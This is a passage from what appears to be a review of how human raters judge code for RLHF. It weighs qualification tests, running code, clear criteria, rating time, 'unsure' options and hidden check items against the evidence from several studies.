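| Hidden check items | Careless answers, and blind spots that the checks cover | Faults unlike those in the checks |

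Most studies adopt such measures without comparing raters who had them with raters who didn't, so the evidence is largely indirect.

Raters who pass a qualification test can still make many mistakes. Wen and colleagues rejected half of their candidates after a practice round, and the remaining students were still wrong about 31% of the programs before RLHF. The screening may still have helped, since the rejected candidates might have done even worse. The contractors in the critic study were experienced but sometimes didn't know the library in question, which suggests testing raters on the kind of code they will judge rather than on programming in general.

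The argument for having people run code before they judge it is strong, but there is less direct evidence than one might expect. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged code they hadn't run, but their own comparison of judgements with and without output used AI judges. Being able to run code is clearly not enough, because the contractors in the critic study and the students in Wen and colleagues' study could do so and still made mistakes. Running code doesn't make people's preferences clear-cut either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes on BigCodeArena, where people see the programs run, and found that 41% of the pairs of models were so close that it would take more than 300 judgements to separate them reliably.

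There is better evidence for using clear criteria, because people in the critic study agreed more about a specific bug than about overall quality. Raters could therefore be asked whether the averaging function returns zero for an empty list before they are asked which program is better. However, the finding is about agreement, and raters can agree when they apply a badly chosen criterion.

The case for giving raters more time is weaker. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took about 50 minutes and Tufano and colleagues' unaided developers took 42, yet both groups missed many faults. Neither study varied the time allowed, so raters with less time might have missed even more.

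An "unsure" option works only if raters know when they are guessing. Suppose a rater is 90% accurate on 70 of 100 close pairs and can only guess on the other 30. If the rater has to choose every time, 22% of the labels will be wrong. If the rater can skip the 30, the error rate falls to 10%, and the remaining 70 labels carry about as much information as 45 error-free ones, compared with 31 for the full hundred.

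In practice, people's confidence is a poor guide to how reliable their feedback is. None of the developers in Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' study reported low confidence about security, although they left 74% of those pairs undecided. When Huang and colleagues dropped the MultiPref pairs that raters had been least confident about, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on Arena-Hard but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2, another general test. An "unsure" option takes little effort to add and may help somewhat, but it can't reveal a mistake that the rater feels sure about.

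Developers can test a rater's accuracy with hidden check items, whose answers they already know, without relying on the rater's confidence or agreement with other raters. These items are usually used to catch careless people, and a small number of them gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If raters give one verdict per item, a rater who is right 80% of the time will typically score from 71% to 89% on 19 items. Wong and Tan put all 19 check items at the start, which wouldn't reveal a rater who became careless later, so it makes sense to spread them through the work.

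Checks can also expose a mistake that all the raters make, which voting and Dawid-Skene methods can't do. The critic study's inserted bugs would make good checks. If a developer hides a few averaging functions that crash on an empty list among the ordinary tasks, and nearly all the raters approve them, the developer learns that the raters aren't testing that case. The developer can then add it to the instructions or write an automatic test for it. Bugs that users report later could supply the next set of checks.
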